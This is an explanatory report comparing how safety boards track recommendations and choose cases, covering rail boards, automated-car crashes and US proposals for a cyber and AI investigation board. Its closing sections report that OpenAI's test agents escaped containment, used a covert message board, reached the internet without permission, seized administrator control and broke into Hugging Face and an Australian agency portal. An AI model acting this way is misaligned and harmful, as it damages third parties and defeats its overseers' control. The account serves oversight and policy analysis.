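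Of the 219 recommendations the RAIB made from 2021 to 2025, 56.2% were closed by the end of 2025, 29.7% were open, 13.2% had no response yet and 0.9% had an insufficient response. Of those made from 2020 to 2024, which had all had at least a year to close, 67.9% were closed. In April 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that 117 of the more than 1,800 recommendations made since the RAIB began work were outstanding, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). That would make the closed share about 94%. The three percentages differ mainly because older recommendations have had longer to close.

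The RAIB can record a formal concern if it disagrees with how a recommendation was handled. A red concern means nobody has acted, a blue one means the action was inappropriate or insufficient, and a white one means the recipient took substantial action but the RAIB is still worried about the underlying risk. Its latest annual report lists two white concerns, both from a collision between passenger trains near Salisbury in October 2021.

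In one of the Salisbury recommendations, the RAIB asked Network Rail to reconsider its decision not to apply newer guidance on automatic braking equipment to existing signals. Network Rail concluded that applying it across the network would not be reasonably practicable. The ORR obtained Network Rail's cost-benefit evidence and closed the recommendation. Closing it was defensible because the RAIB had asked only for a review, but it did not remove the risk that prompted the request.

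None of this appears in the public register. *RAIB summary of recommendation status 2025* (2026), which the RAIB published on the same day as its annual report, lists both Salisbury recommendations as implemented and shows no RAIB concern about either.

Dividing the work has also caused confusion about who is responsible. Lord Pack told the House of Lords that the Department for Transport had said the regulator, the ORR, was responsible for the list of outstanding recommendations, but the ORR had said part of the list was not its job. The minister promised to look into it. The confusion may arise because the RAIB can also send recommendations to public bodies that the ORR does not regulate, and these bodies must reply directly to the RAIB.

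### Investigator or regulator?

A regulator has practical advantages in tracking recommendations. The ORR deals with railway companies all the time and has a legal duty to make sure they consider recommendations and act where required. The RAIB, with an annual budget of about £6.1 million, could not easily do the same across the whole network. The ORR's reports can also be detailed. In a letter to the RAIB about the 2020 derailment at Carmont in Scotland, the ORR's Oliver Stewart (2025) gave separate updates on ten recommendations, eight of which were still open three years after the investigation report.

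The weakness of having a regulator track recommendations is that the regulator may itself be part of the problem. After a train struck a person at Eden Park station in London in 2020, the RAIB addressed one recommendation to the ORR itself, and that recommendation remains open. In Canada, most TSB recommendations go to Transport Canada, so if the department also tracked them, it would usually be assessing its own response.

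Who should check the response to a recommendation therefore depends on who received it. A regulator is well placed to check a company, but an investigator or another independent body should judge the regulator. The RAIB's recorded concerns are a useful compromise, since the regulator does most of the checking and the investigators can still object in public. These concerns would be more useful if they appeared in the register beside the grade.

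### Australia's ranking by public benefit

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) covers aviation, shipping and railways. Its chief commissioner, Angus Mitchell, said in Australian Aviation's *'We have to get it right'* that it receives about 18,000 notifications a year, which staff reduce to about 9,000 separate events. According to the ATSB's *Investigation prioritisation*, it favours cases with the most potential to improve safety "for the greatest public benefit". It also gives particular attention to serious incidents and patterns, because it thinks investigators can often learn more from them.

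This ranking gives heavy weight to public exposure. The ATSB's *Aviation safety investigation in Australia* lists passenger and medical flights as the first priority. In an open letter about six investigations into incidents at Sydney Airport, Mitchell gave the highest priority to large aircraft carrying fare-paying passengers (Safety Solutions' *ATSB Chief Commissioner publishes open letter on Sydney Airport investigations* (2026)). A near miss between airliners can therefore come before a fatal crash in a private plane. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent the largest loss of life, but private pilots may get fewer lessons from their own accidents. The ATSB partly makes up for this by recording every reported event in a database, which it analyses for trends.

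The Australian National Audit Office examined the process in 2019. Directors and senior staff met every working day to decide which new reports to investigate or follow up. They received 50 to 70 notifications a day, of which about three were accidents or serious incidents. The auditors found the meetings efficient and effective at directing effort towards cases likely to improve safety.

The ATSB has four levels of investigation. The lowest is a short investigation, in which staff interview those involved, collect documents and images, and analyse a common type of event (ATSB's *Occurrence investigation levels*). At the time of the audit, one investigator usually handled each one and was expected to need 13 working days, compared with 80 for a complex investigation. A short investigation cost about A$9,500 on average and a complex one about A$125,000, though staff had not recorded costs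 consistently.

The directors lacked a clear view of how much work their investigators already had. The ATSB expected each lead investigator to run two investigations at once, but in November 2018 the average was three. One person was leading six and helping with another 28. The auditors concluded that a good selection process must consider existing workload as well as the merits of each new case.

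The ATSB aimed to publish 90% of its complex investigations within twelve months, but missed its targets in all eight years the auditors examined. In 2017–18 it published only 12% on time. The share of short investigations finished within four months fell from 88% to 41% after the ATSB disbanded the team dedicated to them in June 2017, though the bureau thought the drop probably had several causes. It agreed to all four of the auditors' recommendations, including one to set more realistic targets. These figures are old, but Canada's recent delays suggest that the problem is not limited to Australia and that good selection rules don't solve it.

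### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The three systems divide the work differently:

| | Canada | Britain (rail) | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | TSB directors of investigations | RAIB | ATSB directors; a minister can order an investigation |
| By what rule | Six classes based on harm and likely lessons | A duty to investigate serious accidents and some near misses; discretion over others | Greatest expected safety benefit to the public |
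| Who tracks | TSB | Mostly the ORR, which reports to the RAIB | ATSB, which publishes a list of unaddressed safety issues |
| Who verifies | TSB, when it grades the reply | Mostly the ORR; the RAIB can record a concern | Not stated |

It is tempting to compare Canada's 84% with the NTSB's 82% and Britain's 56.2%, and conclude that British railways are the least willing to listen. But each figure measures something different:

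| Figure | What counts as success | Which recommendations it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB, 82% | The recipient did what the board asked or met its aim in another way | Those closed as acceptable or unacceptable since 1967 |
| TSB, 84% | The board judges that the action will eliminate or substantially reduce the hazard | All since 1990, including open ones |
| RAIB, 56.2% | The recipient considered the request, then acted or justified not acting | All from 2021 to 2025, including open ones |

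The British definition of success is the easiest to meet, yet the British figure is the lowest, because some of the recommendations were only weeks old when the RAIB counted them. The TSB closes a recommendation only when the response is fully satisfactory, so if it used the NTSB's formula, which leaves out open recommendations, its rate would be 100% even with 78 still outstanding.

The NTSB and the TSB grade responses to their own recommendations, while the RAIB's figure mostly reflects the regulator's view. A board can raise its score by asking for less, because a request to review a decision is easier to satisfy than one for new equipment on every train.

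The fully satisfactory share also depends on which modes of transport a board covers. An older TSB release, *TSB Calls for Swifter Action on Outstanding Safety Recommendations*, puts it at 74% overall, but 90% for railways and 60% for aviation. A Canadian board that covered only railways, as the RAIB does, would have reported 90% from the same record.

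## Crashes of automated cars: the first AI cases before a safety board

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a lorry crossing its path near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but relies on the driver to watch the road and take over. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. This was the first fatal crash involving partial automation that the NTSB investigated.

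### Williston and the six carmakers

Autopilot monitored the driver's attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. On the Williston trip it was on for 37 minutes but detected the driver's hands for only 25 seconds, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026). Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways without crossing traffic, but the software let drivers use it on other roads. In September 2017 the board found that the lorry driver had failed to give way and that the Tesla driver had relied too heavily on the automation. It also faulted Tesla's design for allowing this.

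The board sent the same two recommendations to the six carmakers then selling such systems in the United States: Tesla, BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Volkswagen and Volvo. The first (H-17-41) was to stop their systems from working in conditions they were not designed for, and the second (H-17-42) was to find a better way of detecting whether the driver was paying attention.

Five of the six carmakers replied. In February 2020 the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that 881 days had passed without an answer from Tesla.

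In March 2026 the board still rated five carmakers' responses to H-17-42 acceptable and one unacceptable. It did not name the company with the unacceptable response, though Tesla is the obvious candidate. All six files were still open, so even the companies with acceptable plans had not satisfied the board after more than eight years.

### Similar crashes and a late recall

Six months after the board made its recommendations, a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a concrete barrier at Mountain View, California, killing its driver, who had been playing a game on his phone. In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing a road at Delray Beach, Florida, killing its driver. This crash closely resembled the one at Williston.

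The two crashes bear on different recommendations. The Mountain View crash happened on a motorway, where Autopilot was meant to work, so limiting it to suitable roads would not have helped. Better monitoring might have, because the driver was distracted. At Delray Beach, a limit would have kept Autopilot off the road. The driver had switched it on only about ten seconds before the crash, which left little time for an attention warning. Either driver might still have died if Tesla had acted on the recommendations, but each crash involved a weakness that the board had already described to the company.

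Tesla told the board that it was unnecessary to limit where Autopilot worked because the driver decides where it is safe to use. The drivers in the Williston and Delray Beach crashes had both decided to use it on roads with crossing traffic.

After Mountain View, the board asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, to evaluate Autopilot and make sure Tesla corrected any defects. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added warnings and checks on drivers' attention. The recall came more than six years after the board's first request and required a regulator with legal powers. In April 2024 NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, because crashes had continued. In March 2026 the board still listed its request to NHTSA as open, though it rated the agency's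 response acceptable.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018 a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike Autopilot, Uber's system was meant to do all the driving. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a marked crossing. Once the system calculated that a collision was imminent, it waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's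 own emergency braking while the test software was in control.

The board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash. It named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had recently cut the staff in each car from two to one, and managers rarely reviewed the recordings of drivers. The board also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's own impairment as contributing factors.

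Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The board, by contrast, addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations. It asked Uber to finish introducing a safety management system. By then Uber had removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on and gone back to two people in each car. In December 2020, little more than a year after the report, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving business to another developer, Aurora. A board following up a recommendation to a young technology company may have to find out who now owns the system.

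The board asked NHTSA to require a safety assessment from every company testing automated cars on public roads, and to review these assessments. NHTSA kept them voluntary. In 2021 it began requiring crash reports. These help it find problems after a crash, but the reporting rule does not require anyone to check a company's precautions beforehand.

### Why the board chose these crashes

Carmakers reported roughly 2,900 crashes involving partial automation from July 2021 to December 2025. The board's highway office, which can choose its cases, started 16 investigations of all kinds in 2025. At the end of the year, two of its 21 major open investigations concerned automated driving, according to the NTSB. The office says new technologies, such as automated vehicles, can justify an investigation.

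The board's choices fit that policy. The Williston and Tempe crashes were each the first fatal one of their kind, and the later Tesla crashes let the board check whether problems it had already identified were continuing. The two Ford crashes it investigated next happened eight days apart and involved a newer system that let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

The board does not choose cases by severity alone. It investigated a January 2018 crash in Culver City, California, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine and nobody was hurt. It later opened a case about driverless cars passing school buses, although no crash had occurred.

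Choosing cases for their novelty is a good way to find new hazards, but a few unusual crashes cannot show how often a system fails. Estimating that rate requires data on the crashes that nobody investigates.

### What the crash-reporting order collects

NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. For partial automation, they must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and at least one of these applies:

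- somebody died or went to hospital;
- a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was involved;
- an airbag deployed;
- a vehicle had to be towed away.

Separate requirements cover cars with more advanced automation. NHTSA publishes most of what it receives.

The reporting rules changed on 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days to report any of these crashes, whereas they previously had one day for the most serious. Driverless-car crashes that only damage property also no longer need to be reported if the damage is below $1,000. A drop in reported driverless crashes after that date could therefore come from the new threshold, even if the cars are no safer.

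The time limit also starts only when the company learns of the crash. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio, Texas, from an online forum post nearly two weeks later. It learned of another in Philadelphia about a month after it happened, when the NTSB asked about it.

Tesla receives a lot of crash data wirelessly from its cars. By the end of 2025 it had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of all reports on crashes involving partial automation, and 83% of its reports came from this data. Ford filed 35, at most two of them from such data, and nine carmakers filed fewer than ten each. Yet in the 2023 model year, more than half of new cars from a group of major manufacturers other than Tesla had the necessary equipment. The NTSB concluded that companies were probably underreporting these crashes, and that the gap was partly due to differences in how they learned of them.

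Tesla's large total therefore does not prove that its cars crash more often. To compare carmakers fairly, NHTSA would need equally complete reports from each and the distance each one's cars drove with the system on. The board asked NHTSA in 2017 to collect those distances.

Individual reports also need checking. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, an entry in an online registry, reproduces Waymo's account of a September 2026 collision in Atlanta, in which another car hit the driverless car from behind while it waited at a red light. The crash's presence in the data does not show whether the software failed. Waymo listed the worst injury in a 2024 Los Angeles crash as "Serious" after receiving an allegation of injury, but police described the injuries as mild to moderate, according to The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo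 vehicle in autonomous mode from behind*.

The reports are most useful as leads. NHTSA can use them to spot a possible defect or a group of similar crashes, which investigators can then examine using vehicle data and other evidence.

### Ford's BlueCruise

The San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes happened at night in February and March 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, hit a stationary car at more than 70 miles per hour. Neither the Ford drivers nor the system braked. Three people died, all of whom had been travelling in the stationary cars.

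Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 miles per hour, because sensors can mistake a bridge or sign for a car and cause sudden braking. The separate emergency braking system did not activate either, so avoiding a collision at that speed depended on the driver.

A camera system was supposed to warn drivers who looked away from the road for five seconds. In San Antonio, the driver was looking for directions on the car's screen. He glanced at the road three times in the last five seconds before the crash, for a total of one second, and each glance restarted the timer. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably using a phone. When investigators had someone hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel of an identical car and look at it, the system recorded that person as watching the road.

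The board named driver inattention as the probable cause of both crashes, along with alcohol in Philadelphia. According to the journalist Shepardson, Ford pointed out that one driver was drunk and said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration". But the San Antonio driver showed no signs of intoxication, and the monitoring system failed to stop him from looking away.

Ford was not among the six carmakers that received the 2017 recommendations, because it did not yet sell such a system. It had still adopted some of what the board wanted, including a camera to monitor drivers and a limit on hands-free driving to mapped motorways. A board that sends recommendations only to companies already selling a product needs a way to reach those that enter the market later.

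The board made six new recommendations in March 2026. In two of them, it asked Ford to detect repeated short glances and phone use, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit speeding. These two cover only new vehicles, so Ford could meet them without changing the cars it has already sold. The other four went to the Department of Transportation and NHTSA and cover design guidelines, automatic crash notification, data recording and driver monitoring.

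The data recommendation repeats a request for better records that the board made after the Williston crash. The San Antonio car's main BlueCruise module did not record the crash, and investigators needed Ford's help to establish that the system had been on in either car. NHTSA planned to consider rules for recording data on partial automation but dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union has required new car models to record the operation of their safety systems since July 2022, so the technology is available.

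In the same report the board closed six earlier recommendations. The last column applies the definitions in its annual report.

| Request | Recipient | Grade at closure | Effect on the acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the data needed after a crash (2017) | Department of Transportation | Unacceptable, superseded | None |
| Have new cars record those data (2017) | NHTSA | Unacceptable, superseded | None |
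| Require reports of crashes and distances driven (2017) | NHTSA | Unacceptable, superseded | None |
| Develop standards for driver monitoring (2020) | NHTSA | Acceptable, superseded | None |
| Require monitoring that meets those standards (2020) | NHTSA | Acceptable, superseded | None |
| Help develop the standards (2020) | SAE International, an engineering standards body | Unacceptable, no response | Lowers it |

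The board judged four of the six responses unacceptable, but only one of those four lowers the acceptance rate. The two acceptable grades are also generous, because NHTSA had done research but had not produced a standard or required anyone to meet one. In one case, the board gave the new data recommendation an unacceptable grade from the start, which preserved the history of refusal.

Board member Thomas Chapman accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership" on driver assistance, Shepardson reported. NHTSA said it would review the recommendations and had three investigations of BlueCruise under way. NTSB (2026) formally sent the recommendations to the Transportation Secretary on 14 April, so the department's reply was due by 13 July.

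### Waymo and the school buses

In January 2026 the board opened an investigation into why Waymo's driverless taxis kept passing school buses that had stopped for children in Austin, Texas. The city's school district had counted about two dozen cases, none involving a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). These were near misses at most, so a crash-reporting order would not have captured them. The district could report them because its buses carry cameras.

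In one case, on 12 January, the car stopped correctly for a bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the arms were still extended. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also records five other vehicles passing the same bus.

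Waymo said it was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. The other five vehicles show that people break this rule too, but we can't tell from one street corner which group breaks it more often. The case shows that an investigation of a driverless car has to include the people who assist it. Correcting the software that recognises buses may not help if the car can still act on a wrong answer from a person.

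NHTSA had opened its own investigation in October 2025, and that December Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software update. Waymo said it had finished installing the update by 17 November, eight weeks before the incident with the remote assistant. The board later added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

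On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That could mean later changes helped, but citations depend on somebody noticing and reporting the car. If the board had accepted the recall as proof that the work was complete, it would have closed the file too early.

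The board is also investigating a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A nine-year-old girl ran into the road between stopped cars near her school, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit her. She had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

Both Waymo investigations were still open in September 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report on the Austin cases to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean early 2027 at the soonest. Waymo issued two more recalls in November 2026, over closed motorway lanes and places where people direct traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Waymo may have replaced the software under investigation by the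 time the board reports, so the board will need to check which faults remain.

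## The US Cyber Safety Review Board and the bills to replace it

The NTSB could investigate Waymo's software because the software was driving cars. The United States had no safety board for software in general until President Joe Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the NTSB, by executive order in May 2021. The board had completed three reviews and was in the middle of a fourth when the next administration dismissed its members in January 2025. Members of Congress have proposed new boards after an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

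### Members with other jobs

The order placed the board under the Department of Homeland Security and drew its members from government and industry. In January 2024 it had 15 members, all with other jobs, according to testimony in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). Tarah Wheeler, who runs a cybersecurity company, told the senators that an NTSB built this way would consist of the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and Delta's chief revenue officer.

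Board members from industry see attacks that officials may not, but they may also have to judge a competitor. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, said its 80 member companies disagreed about whether firms like theirs belonged on the board. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued that people with no possible conflict of interest would know too little about the systems they were investigating. He suggested a core of full-time members, with substitutes for anyone who had to stand aside.

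The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and the department asked Congress for subpoena power. Wheeler said that the real answers often lay "about three layers deeper" than what companies were telling the board. But she opposed giving the board this power as it stood, because industry members could seem to be using it against competitors and officials to regulate indirectly. She wanted an independent agency with full-time investigators to have it instead.

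Miller thought any subpoena power was premature while the government was still writing rules on which cyber incidents companies must report. He also feared it would damage companies' cooperation with the federal cybersecurity agency, which hosted the board. Herr replied that incident reports were like labels on folders, and an investigation supplied the contents. He was probably right that reporting rules could not replace an investigation, since a company's first report seldom explains why its defences failed. The worry about competitors is harder to answer without changing who sits on the board.

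### Who chose the cases

The order required the board to meet after any cyber incident serious enough for the government to form a special coordination group. Officials decided whether to form that group, so the requirement depended on their judgment. The president or the Secretary of Homeland Security could also convene the board at any other time.

The order named the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds as the subject of the board's first review. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to the company's network software and used it to enter several US government agencies. The board never reviewed the attack. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2024 that officials thought others had already studied it closely.

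That was a reasonable argument for saving effort, but skipping the SolarWinds review may have delayed attention to weaknesses in the systems that check users' identities. Miller told the senators that the SolarWinds hackers had also attacked these systems, which he considered critical to cloud security. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to forge proof of identity and read US officials' email. Nobody can say whether a SolarWinds review would have led Microsoft to protect that key better.

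Unlike the NTSB, the cyber board did not have to tell Congress why it had skipped a required review. Wheeler warned that secrecy about how the board chose cases could reduce trust in its impartiality, and Miller wanted public criteria written with industry's help. Herr proposed that the board regularly review its criteria and the cases it had chosen under them.

### Three reviews

The first review, published in July 2022, covered Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to record their activity. A flaw disclosed in December 2021 let attackers run their own code on affected computers. The board warned that vulnerable copies could remain in use for a decade or longer. Miller called Log4j an obvious choice because the problem was so widespread.

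His members had more doubts about the second review, from August 2023. It covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had broken into large companies by tricking staff and taking over phone numbers. Miller said the report strayed into similar attacks by others and repeated advice companies had already heard. Herr wanted the board to investigate specific incidents, because other bodies already studied particular groups of attackers. Senator Maggie Hassan counted at least 14 government bodies that reviewed cyber incidents in some form.

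Wheeler complained that both reports lacked depth. She said their advice came down to "patch stuff and use better multifactor authentication", which her field already knew, and compared it to telling a pilot not to fly into the ground again. She wanted the board to trace each step at which an organisation's procedures had failed. She cited as an example a British report on WannaCry, a 2017 attack that badly disrupted the National Health Service. The report appeared six months after the attack and explained how to defend against that whole class of problem.

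The third review, published in April 2024, came closer to what she had asked for. It examined the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service, which affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of errors by Microsoft and what it called an inadequate security culture. The board's deputy chair, who worked for Google, recused herself from the review.

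The board also caught an error that the public could not have found. In September 2023, Microsoft published an account of how the hackers probably got the key. In November, it admitted to the board that the account was inaccurate, but it did not correct the account until March 2024, when the review was nearly finished. Neither Microsoft nor the board established how the hackers got the key.

Microsoft cooperated with the review, so the lack of subpoena power did not prevent the board's most critical report. But Microsoft sells a lot of software to the US government, so it had strong reasons to cooperate. A company with less government business might have told the board much less.

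### Recommendations without a register

The three reports made 54 recommendations: 19 on Log4j, 10 on Lapsus$ and 25 on the Microsoft intrusion. The executive order did not require recipients to reply, or the board to publish what recipients did. There is no acceptance rate to compare with those of the transport boards.

At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that many of the NTSB's excellent recommendations were never carried out, and asked how a cyber board could do better. Herr pointed out that the NTSB can direct most of its aviation advice to the FAA, which has to consider it, while advice on software may be meant for thousands of companies and agencies. He suggested that Congress consider requiring the two or three most important federal agencies to explain how they had responded to each report. This would not reach private companies directly, but it would at least produce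 replies that someone could count.

Senator Jacky Rosen asked how agencies were using the recommendations. Wheeler gave no figures and suggested that the response had been limited because the advice was so simple. Rosen raised the only example of follow-up at the hearing, a Federal Communications Commission advisory that cited the Lapsus$ report and warned mobile phone companies about criminals who take over customers' numbers. The advisory shows that a regulator read the report, but not that any phone company changed its procedures.

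Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that 16 of the 25 recommendations in the board's third report applied to his company and that it was acting on all of them. Microsoft was reporting on its own progress, and seven months later the board had no members left to check the claim.

### The end of the board

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The department said it was eliminating the misuse of resources. The board was then reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telecommunications companies, and had published no findings from that review.

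Members of Congress had to seek answers from the companies. According to CyberScoop, Senator Maria Cantwell claimed that telecoms companies had blocked the release of a report on Salt Typhoon, and she wanted hearings to make AT&T and Verizon disclose how they had responded to the hacks. A hearing can force executives to answer in public, but senators have no team of engineers to examine the networks.

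The Biden administration had asked Congress to make the board permanent, but Congress had not. The law sets out the NTSB's duties, so a department cannot end them with a memorandum. Herr had told the senators to expect a long process, because the United States first set up a body to investigate civil aviation accidents in the 1920s and the NTSB did not take its present form until the 1970s.

### Senator Markey's board

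In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, which Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, describes. Its design is much closer to the NTSB's than the Cyber Safety Review Board's was:

| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | Markey's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order | Act of Congress, if it passes |
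| Members | Five, confirmed by the Senate | 15 in January 2024, from government and industry | Five, confirmed by the Senate |
| Political balance | At most three from one party | No rule | At most three from one party |
| Subpoena power | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main cases | Transport accidents | Major cyber incidents chosen by officials | Hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure |
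| Duty to answer recommendations | Transportation Secretary, within 90 days | None | None reported |

The board would have its own engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts. It would coordinate with the Commerce Secretary but work separately from regulators' enforcement, and could not assign legal fault or liability. Miller's objection that companies might subpoena their competitors would not apply to such a board, as long as its members had no ties to the industry.

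Markey mainly argues that the public learns about these incidents "piecemeal", from companies with little incentive to disclose their own failures. AI companies allow some outside testers in, but they control the scope, terms and timing of the work. Microsoft's slow correction in 2024 supports Markey's argument by showing that a company can leave a wrong explanation in place for months, even while investigators are asking about it.

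The bill also covers near misses, defined as unauthorised hacks by agents that were "narrowly averted". This is more specific than the British rail rule about "slightly different circumstances", but it could miss important cases. If an agent breaks into a small company's computers and does no damage, nobody has averted the hack, and the company may not count as critical infrastructure. Hugging Face might qualify, because the US government treats information technology as a critical sector, but that would depend on how broadly the board read the term.

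Other cases could fall outside the bill because they happened abroad. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the country's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it emailed a general government inbox. The agents belonged to an American company, but the portal was not a US federal system. A trigger based on what the AI did, wherever the victim was, would cover this case more clearly.

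The board could also examine weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal regulation, so it could study a pattern without waiting for a disaster. But the bill is about cyberattacks. At the 2024 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley focused on a chatbot that had reportedly encouraged a man to kill himself. Neither Markey's board nor a revived Cyber Safety Review Board would be the obvious body to investigate a death like that.

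### The other proposals

A bipartisan bill followed in November. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links it to a series of technology outages. Outages can happen without an attack, so a board that reviewed them could also look at ordinary software failures. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents and closer coordination between technology providers and the federal cybersecurity agency.

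A July 2026 draft bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary 90 days from enactment to set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. The secretary and the heads of the federal standards institute and the cybersecurity agency would each choose some of its members. The government could form such a board faster than one whose members need Senate confirmation, but officials would again be choosing the people who might have to criticise their agencies. The board's remit to "address artificial intelligence risks" is also much broader than investigating incidents.

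Other proposals would produce evidence for investigators without creating a new board. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, according to the Office of Representative Lieu. These records would include telemetry and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Preserving records matters even if Congress never creates a board, because investigators cannot recover logs that a company has deleted.

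Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Frontier developers would have to report incidents and follow safety frameworks, and could face civil penalties. The government could also use emergency powers to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes no separate body to investigate causes. The regulator that fines companies might therefore also investigate incidents, a combination that transport boards avoid.

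Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating another bipartisan AI safety bill in September, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Cruz and Thune are Republicans, so their support could matter more to a new board's chances than the details of Markey's bill.

### Why Congress may not act

Smalley (2026) notes in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that the White House has steadily opposed regulating AI. Only seven of the 26 founding members of the new House AI safety caucus are Republicans. The caucus says it wants "targeted" measures that will not harm innovation. An investigation board could fit, because it would not license models or tell companies what to build.

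Some lawmakers doubt that new laws are necessary. At a House subcommittee hearing on 2 December, members indicated that existing legislation might be enough to deal with AI-driven cyberattacks (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing the laws it already had (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

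Better enforcement would not replace a board, because an AI agent can cause harm even when its developer has complied with every rule. But if the complaint is right, a board would send many of its recommendations to the same agencies that do not use the powers they have. Unless those agencies had to reply and their replies were kept on public record, they could ignore the board as easily as they could the last one.

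House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and push for new rules. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

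## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The United States no longer had a safety board for software, so OpenAI decided what to investigate, which outsiders to invite and what to publish. Platformer pointed out that no rule required OpenAI to disclose as much as it did.

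### Warning signs from May to July

OpenAI meant most of these agents to work alone and many to work without internet access. Its technical report, published on 26 August, shows that staff had seen agents break both restrictions well before the break-in of 11 to 13 July.

| Date | What OpenAI saw | How it responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage still did not know about the message board |
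| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents in a hacking test, who were using a message board and reaching other parts of the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashed an internal service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline, fixed the known flaw and restarted the tests on 7 July |
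| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | Another security alert pointed to the hacking tests | OpenAI began stopping the tests, made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it on 21 July |

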